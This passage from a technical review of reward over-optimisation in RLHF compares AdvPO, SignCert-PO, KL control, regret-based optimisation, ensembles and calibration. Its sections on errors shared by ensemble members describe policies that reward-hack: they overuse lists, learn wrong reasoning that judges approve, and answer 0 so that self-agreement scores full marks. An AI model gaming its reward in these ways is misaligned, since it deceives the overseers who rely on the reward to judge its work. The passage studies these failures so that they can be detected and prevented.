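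GPT-4 and human labellers compared the resulting models. On the Reddit summaries, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18% and a variance-penalised ensemble of three smaller reward models by 77% to 20%. On a dialogue task, it beat PPO by 31% to 20%, with ties in the rest.

Much of AdvPO's advantage in summarisation seems to come from the reference responses. AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%, almost the same margin as against PPO. PPO with reference responses but no uncertainty estimate lost to AdvPO by only 55% to 39%. This 16-point difference is a better measure of what the uncertainty estimate adds than the margin over PPO without reference responses.

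### SignCert-PO

In GRPO and similar algorithms, a response becomes more likely if its reward is above its group's average and less likely if it is below. The difference from the average is the response's advantage, A. Ono and colleagues argue that reward hacking often happens because reward-model error gives the advantage the wrong sign, so that training reinforces a bad response. Their algorithm, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's last-layer weights would have to change to flip each sign:

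$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert}$$

Here h is the response's embedding and h̄ is the group's average. If a response has a small advantage, or looks very unlike the rest of its group, a small error can flip the advantage's sign. The algorithm multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against.

Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5, and ε is 0.1. If the first is at a distance of 2 from the group's average embedding, its advantage falls to 0.3. If the second is at a distance of 10, its advantage falls to −0.5, and training makes it less likely. A response at the same distance with an advantage of −0.5 would rise to +0.5. SignCert-PO therefore moves the advantages of doubtful responses towards zero, and past it if the distance is large enough, whereas an ensemble's variance penalty always lowers their reward. The trainer sets ε by choosing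 what fraction of responses should have the sign of their advantage reversed, and Ono and colleagues tried fractions from 10% to 50%.

Tests of the method used gold reward models on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm's instructions. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's response above the dataset's reference response. Plain RL is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The ensemble has three members and subtracts a penalty when they disagree.

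| Task and policy | Before RL | Plain RL | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
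| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than plain RL in all four summarisation experiments, and for Pythia 1B it left the policy worse than before training. Its members were smaller than the other methods' reward models, with 410 million parameters each in the Pythia 1B experiment, but using three members with 1 billion parameters each did no better (5.9%).

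These results conflict with Coste's, possibly because the set-ups differ. In Coste's experiments, ensembles of three had also done noticeably worse than ensembles of four or five. Ono and colleagues describe their deduction as proportional to the standard deviation rather than the variance, which penalises small disagreements relatively more and large ones less. The tasks and algorithms differed too. At the least, the success of ensembles in 2023 doesn't guarantee success on a new task.

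#### The KL coefficient still matters

Ono's group also varied β for Pythia 1B on the summaries. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with and without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate and gold reward than plain RL. Correcting unreliable advantages therefore made a weak KL penalty more effective but couldn't replace it. Raising β in plain RL kept the policy closer to the reference, but plain RL didn't reach SignCert-PO's best gold reward at any β tried.

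At β = 0.01, plain RL ended at 21.0% and SignCert-PO at 60.0%. Most of this gap comes from over-optimisation that well-timed early stopping would have avoided, since plain RL peaked at 55.8% before losing most of the gain, and SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. The method's advantage would therefore look smaller to a trainer who could watch the true reward and stop at the best point. But a trainer without a gold model has no easy way to find that point, and SignCert-PO ended within about 2 points of its best without needing to find it.

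SignCert-PO's advantage over plain RL was largest when the reward model was trained on the fewest comparisons, and it narrowed as the data grew. The researchers chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold model, which isn't possible in real training.

### Does a KL limit repair the reward?

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects to KL control in general because it limits how far the policy can optimise a faulty reward but does not correct that reward. KL control can also hold back real improvements. Raising β never puts a good response ahead of a bad one that the reward model prefers.

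The paper instead proposes planning for a range of plausible reward functions. The usual way to do this, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. The paper's method minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best policy's reward under the same reward function.

In a hypothetical case, responses A and B have proxy rewards of 1 and 1.5, and the absolute errors in the two scores add up to at most 1 point. DRO gives each response a probability of 50%, even though B has the higher score, because any lean towards B lets an adversary do more damage by lowering B's reward. Minimising regret gives B a probability of 75%. The resulting policy loses 0.375 points compared with always choosing A, whether B turns out to be worth only 0.5 or A turns out to be worth 2. As the possible error grows, the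 regret method also approaches equal probabilities.

In the paper's experiments, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 with the regret method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with DRO. A correction that is too cautious can therefore do worse than no correction, which may also explain the ensemble's 6.1%.

The alternatives to a KL limit don't repair the reward either. An ensemble's variance, AdvPO's U and SignCert-PO's Δ all indicate where the reward model may be wrong, but not what the right score would be. Even the regret method, which has no explicit KL penalty, sets the size of the error it allows for from the policy's measured KL. Retraining the reward model comes closer to a repair. When Ono and colleagues retrained theirs every 100,000 samples to keep it accurate as the policy drifted, plain RL's final win rate on Pythia 1B rose from 21.0% to 57.6%, almost as high as with SignCert-PO.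 Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%.

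## When the estimate of reward-model error is biased

A penalty based on an error estimate protects the policy only against errors that the estimate detects. If the estimate is the disagreement within a reward-model ensemble, it misses any error that all the members make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that policies exploited such errors.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

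Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article. For the first two tasks, the researchers used human preferences, whereas Coste's group had used labels from a gold model.

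The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data, averaging 71.4% on Reddit summaries at 3 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Their scores differed much more when each model picked the best of 64 summaries. On average, the model scored its own picks at 2.88, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy scored them at 2.63, and models from other pretrained copies scored them at 2.35. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed, as Coste's did, would therefore detect a gap of 0.25, while one that also varies the pretrained copy would detect a gap of 0.53.

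The group then built ensembles of five reward models, starting either from one pretrained model or from five different ones. In best-of-64 sampling, a larger T5 reward model rated the chosen summary above the supervised model's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretrained model, and 90.0% with an ensemble from five. In reinforcement learning, ensembles from five pretrained models led to over-optimisation only at the smallest size. However, the T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data, showed more reward hacking.

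### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein's group identified five changes in the policies' outputs that the ensembles did not prevent. In the helpful-assistant task, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its members used alone. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

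Even a small shared error can have this effect. In a hypothetical calculation, the reference policy uses lists in 8% of its answers, and lists are no better or worse than plain text. At β = 0.05, the value in that run, the optimal policy uses lists half the time if the ensemble overrates them by only 0.12 points. The change adds 0.61 nats of drift, so the KL penalty is 0.03 points. A 0.12-point lead corresponds to a predicted preference of 53%, and distinguishing that from an even split at two standard errors would take about 1,100 comparisons.

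Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can move the policy towards responses where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Other estimates that ignore distance from the training data may fail in the same way. AdvPO's estimate grows with distance, but it measures distance in the reward model's own embedding, so it can't detect a flaw in that embedding.

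More recent experiments with language models as judges had similar results. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a policy for solutions to school mathematics problems that an ensemble of evaluators approved. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators approved even though the solutions were wrong.

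Agreement among a policy's own samples is even less reliable, because the policy can learn to produce that agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that earned a reward when its answer matched the majority of its answers to the same question. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated science questions, even after its reasoning had reached the right answer. Because all the samples agreed, the model received the full reward, and an estimate of reward-model error based on their disagreement would have been zero.

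### What disagreement can measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each ensemble member's error into a part shared by all members and a part specific to that member. Averaging does not reduce the shared part, which creates no disagreement because it is the same for every member. The specific parts create disagreement but partly cancel in the mean.

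The table applies their formulas to five members whose errors each have variance 1.

| Correlation between errors | Expected variance among the five scores | Error variance of their mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4/9 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Disagreement can therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the error variance of the mean. With independent errors, it is five times that variance, and a penalty based on it would be too cautious. At a correlation of 0.75, it is less than a third of that variance.

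A trainer can't find the right row from the scores alone. If every reward model in the ensemble adds a point for lists, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that identifying a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions.

### Errors measured on old responses

Held-out loss has a different weakness, since it usually comes from responses like those in the reward model's training data. Tang and colleagues apply the chi-squared inequality given earlier to bound the average error when the policy produces different ones:

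$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{train}}}\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\mathrm{train}})}$$

L_train is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, D_train. D_π is the distribution of prompts and responses when the policy is in use, and χ² is twice the chi-squared divergence defined earlier, which must be finite for the bound to hold. The bound also covers changes in the prompts. If one kind of prompt makes up 1% of the training data but 10% of the prompts in use, that change alone gives a factor of 1.35.

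In the Gaussian example, the second square root is exactly exp(KL) when the reward model's training responses come from the reference policy. It is 7.4 at 2 nats, 55 at 4 nats and about 3,000 at 8 nats. The resulting bound is a worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller. In the earlier example with independent error of variance 1 and β = 0.5, the drift was 4 nats and the average error was 2, compared with a bound of 55. The bound is too loose to estimate the error, but it shows that a low held-out loss guarantees little once the policy has drifted several nats.

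Tang and colleagues also note that trainers usually can't observe L_train. A preference label shows which of two responses is better but doesn't give the true reward of either, so the held-out loss on such labels measures the error in the bound only indirectly.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model that can't represent the true reward exactly will fit some responses at the expense of others. The best fit to the responses it was trained on can differ from the best fit to those the policy produces later, so RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data of the same kind.

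Newer estimators still depend on responses collected before the policy drifted. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each score its own uncertainty estimate, calibrated on held-out examples from the training distribution, and notes that severe distribution shift during training may make these estimates less reliable. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several estimators and finds that the best one varies from case to case. It deliberately tests them outside reinforcement learning, so its rankings may not hold for a policy that has drifted.

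### Optimisation towards error

Training favours responses with high scores, and therefore those whose scores are too high. In the same Gaussian example, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 5 on the policy's responses but stays at 1 on a fixed set of reference responses.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, present this as a lemma. They show that a small step that raises the policy's objective also raises the reward model's loss, minus a KL term, on the policy's current responses. They need three conditions:

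- The step increases the mean squared error on those responses.
- The reward model's loss rises at least in proportion to that increase.
- Any increase in the KL penalty is too small to cancel the effect.

The first condition assumes that optimisation finds error, so the lemma can't prove that it does. The condition is plausible when a policy is over-optimising, but it need not always hold. In Ackermann's experiments, for instance, policies trained with regular resets ended up where the reward model was more accurate.

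SAVE, a method from Wang's group, uses the policy's responses to improve the reward model. An extra output of the reward model predicts the average score for each prompt. SAVE treats responses scored well above this average as good and those well below it as bad, and trains the reward model to separate them. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, but only to 76.5% when the researchers froze the policy.

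This modestly supports the idea that a changing policy exposes useful mistakes. Freezing a 3-billion-parameter policy lowered the result by only 0.3 points, about as much as changing the learning rates did. The benchmarks also don't measure the reward model's error on the policy's own responses.

### Five members are too few

Disagreement among ensemble members is also subject to sampling error. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the variance of five normally distributed scores has a relative standard error of √(2/4), or about 71%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 200 members.

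The estimate is right on average, but large underestimates are more common than large overestimates. Under the same assumption, the estimated variance is less than half the true value 26% of the time and more than double it 9% of the time.

Optimisation then favours responses whose uncertainty is underestimated. Suppose ten responses have equal average scores and equal true uncertainty. The variance penalty favours the one with the lowest variance estimate, which is typically about a fifth of the true variance. The estimator therefore understates the variance of the responses that training selects, even if it is unbiased for any single response.

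Some formulas are also biased before any selection. Hahami's exact corrected reward, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], is too high on average when the trainer computes it from a small sample. For example, suppose 80% of all possible reward models would give a response 2 points and the rest would give it 0. At β = 0.5, the correct value is 0.77. But about a third of all five-model ensembles contain no model that gives 0, so their estimate is 2. The average estimate across all five-model ensembles is 1.08.

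### How the bias reaches the policy

With a fixed β or a target KL, a biased error estimate matters only when the trainer uses it to choose the setting. InstructGPT's β came from human ratings of finished policies, so no such estimate was involved. Once training starts, the setting does not respond to the estimate, whether it is right or wrong. (A target KL can still suffer from errors in the KL reading.)

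When β is proportional to the estimated error, bias in the estimate affects every update. Drift in the Gaussian example is σ²/(2β²), so halving the estimate halves β and quadruples the drift. The earlier rule, which set β to a base value multiplied by 1 + (error variance ÷ true variance), is less sensitive. In the same example, halving the estimated error variance lowers β from 1 to 0.75 and raises the drift from 1 nat to 1.8. At the stated penalty of half a point per nat, the net gain falls only from 0.50 to 0.44, because β cannot fall below its base value.

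When the trainer deducts estimated error from the reward, the effect of bias in that estimate depends on how the bias differs between responses. In the earlier two-response example, the variance penalty reduced B's probability from 73% to 31%. If the ensemble's variance for B is 0.25 instead of 1, B's probability is 67%, and the penalty gives almost no protection. If both variances are half as large, B's probability is 52%. A bias that changes both deductions by the same amount has no effect.

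Eisenstein's group found that subtracting the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores from their mean can either raise or lower the final reward, compared with using the mean alone. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task at β = 0.025, the subtraction raised the final reward from 0.04 to 0.24 for ensembles from one pretrained copy, but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for the more varied ensembles.

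### The price of a wrong estimate

The original calculation below roughly estimates how much these mistakes reduce true reward. It takes the relation between β and drift from the Gaussian example, and the relation between drift and true reward from the curve that Gao's group fitted to reinforcement-learning runs. It assumes that β is proportional to the estimate and that a correct estimate would lead to the best possible KL.

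Let x be the square root of the ratio of the actual KL to the best KL. The fitted curve then gives a fraction x(1 − ln x) of the peak gain. For a given x, this fraction is the same for every proxy because the fitted coefficients cancel.

| Estimate ÷ actual error | Drift ÷ best drift | Share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 16 | −155% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 61% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 85% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 60% |

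If the estimate of reward-model error is half the correct size, the gain falls by 39%, whereas an estimate twice the correct size reduces it by only 15%. With an estimate a quarter of the correct size, the policy ends up much worse than before training.

The exact percentages are unreliable because the Gaussian model and Gao's fitted curve describe different reward models. Independent Gaussian errors never cause over-optimisation, whereas the curve measures it. The curve also comes from runs without a penalty. Even so, the asymmetry can justify raising β when the error estimate is uncertain. Suppose a trainer thinks the estimate is equally likely to be half or double the actual error. Under the same assumptions, leaving β alone keeps 73% of the peak gain on average, and raising it by about 50% keeps 82%.

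Eisenstein's experiments directly show a similar asymmetry. The table gives the larger T5 judge's scores for policies on the assistant task. Each ensemble uses the mean of its members' scores.

| β | Single model, 220M | Ensemble from one copy, 220M | Ensemble from five copies, 220M | Ensemble from one copy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 2.48 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
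| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.08 |

For the 220-million-parameter ensemble built from one copy, halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 lowers the score by 1.46 points, while quadrupling it to 0.2 lowers the score by 0.52. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, halving β still raises the score. Setting β too low is therefore worse than setting it too high only once β is low enough to cause over-optimisation. At β = 0.2, the choice of ensemble hardly matters.

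Errors are similarly asymmetric when a reward model only accepts or rejects responses. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) study models that score the individual steps of a solution. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. They attribute this tendency partly to training data in which most steps are correct, although one of the five models they examined tended to reject steps instead.

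They prove that accepting incorrect responses limits the accuracy of best-of-n sampling, however large n becomes, much as shortcuts limited the share of proper solutions in the earlier example of a faulty check. Rejecting correct responses only increases the number of samples needed. A variance penalty does not account for this difference, because it treats possible overrating and underrating alike.

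### A possible feedback loop

Tang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a drifting policy reaches responses where the reward model is less reliable, and further training amplifies the reward model's errors on those responses. An error-dependent β could make this worse. If the ensemble's members come to share an error, the error estimate falls, β falls with it, and the policy drifts further towards that error.

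The loop could also slow the drift. Eisenstein's group found that reward models usually disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, so a β tied to disagreement would rise. In a hypothetical extension of the Gaussian example, β is proportional to the estimate, and a bias halves the estimate at every level of drift.

| As the policy drifts, the estimate | Final drift compared with no bias |
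|---|---|
| rises with the fourth root of KL | 2.5 times |
| does not change | 4 times |
| falls with the fourth root of KL | 16 times |
| falls with the square root of KL | no stable value |

The loop is dangerous only if the estimate falls as drift grows. The experiments above show that disagreement can miss particular shared errors, such as the preference for lists, but they don't show that average disagreement falls as drift grows. A runaway loop is therefore possible but hasn't been established, and trainers should check for one by plotting the estimate against KL.

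### A floor on β and a cap on KL

A floor on β limits how far a falling estimate can weaken the penalty. In the combined calculation, a floor at half the correct β keeps drift to at most four times its best value, so underestimating the error loses at most 39% of the peak gain. The floor also stops the loop. But the trainer has to choose it in advance, and like any fixed β, it depends on the reward scale.

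A cap on KL does not depend on the reward scale or the error estimate, because the trainer raises β whenever the measured KL passes a limit. In the same calculation, capping KL at twice its best value limits the loss from underestimating the error to 8% of the gain. The best KL is still as hard to find, and the cap works only if the measured KL is accurate and the controller doesn't overshoot. These figures come from the model, so they don't show how well either safeguard would work in a real run.

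Neither safeguard corrects the error. The rise in lists from 8% to 50% required only 0.61 nats of KL divergence, which is well below any cap that would allow useful training.

### Fresh labels

New human judgements of the policy's current responses can reveal an error that all the reward models share. They also address the mismatch between those responses and the reward models' old training data. In Ono's experiments, regularly retraining the reward model nearly tripled the final win rate of plain RL on the smallest model.

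Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give a theoretical reason to collect labels in two stages. The trainer first labels responses from the reference policy and fits a reward model, then labels responses from the policy that this model produces. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of labels needed to come within ε of the best penalised objective is the larger of

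$$\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

D measures how large the error on a single response can be when the average error on the reference policy's responses is small. If a trainer wants high accuracy, the second term dominates, and poor coverage by the reference policy no longer multiplies the number of labels needed. A smaller β requires more labels, and halving β quadruples the first term.

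The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the trainer can compute the optimal policy for any reward model. The first assumption rules out the problem that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* describes, in which the reward model can't fit old and new responses equally well.

The new labels must contain information from outside the reward model. SAVE trains the reward model on current responses, but derives the labels from that model's own scores. If the model overrates lists, answers with lists tend to score above the average for their prompt, and SAVE may train the model to prefer them even more.

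Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in an outside judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by every member of the ensemble. If the shared error and the judge's noise each have variance 0.5, the trainer will measure a shared-error variance of 1. Two outside judges with independent mistakes solve this. The trainer calculates the members' errors relative to each judge, and the covariance between the two sets of errors leaves out the judges' noise. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining very different sources, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models may make the same mistakes.

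Counting features of the outputs is an easier check. In a sample of 50 answers, a policy that uses lists 8% of the time should produce about four answers with lists, and one that uses them half the time about 25. A trainer could notice this change long before collecting the 1,100 comparisons needed to detect the small overrating that caused it. But this works only for features that someone has thought to count, and people still have to judge whether the change is an improvement.

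### Calibration

If fresh labels show that the actual error variance is four times the ensemble's estimate, the trainer can multiply every estimate by four. This corrects the average, but the estimate for a response on which all members agree stays at zero.

The reward model's training can also affect calibration. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard preference data record a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. They recommend keeping the labellers' confidence and training with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

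In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a calibrated reward during reinforcement learning. Their company's 26-billion-parameter model estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They adjusted these probabilities with two parameters, which they fitted to 1,024 labelled responses from other models and kept fixed during training. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained for 100 steps improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76.9% for a reward based on the reference answers. Random rewards raised the score by only 0.65 points.

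The reward stayed fairly well calibrated on the policy's own responses, with an average gap of 0.074 between predicted and actual accuracy, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary language-model judge built on the same base model. However, when the researchers trained only on problems that the original policy mostly failed, the reward gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, when only 17% were. The policy still improved, scoring 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the reference answers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

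These results come from a company testing its own model in short runs on problems with definite answers. They suggest that a calibrated reward can remain useful as the policy changes, but also that a reward model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on hard problems. A KL penalty based on that model's probabilities would be too weak on the prompts where the reward was least reliable.
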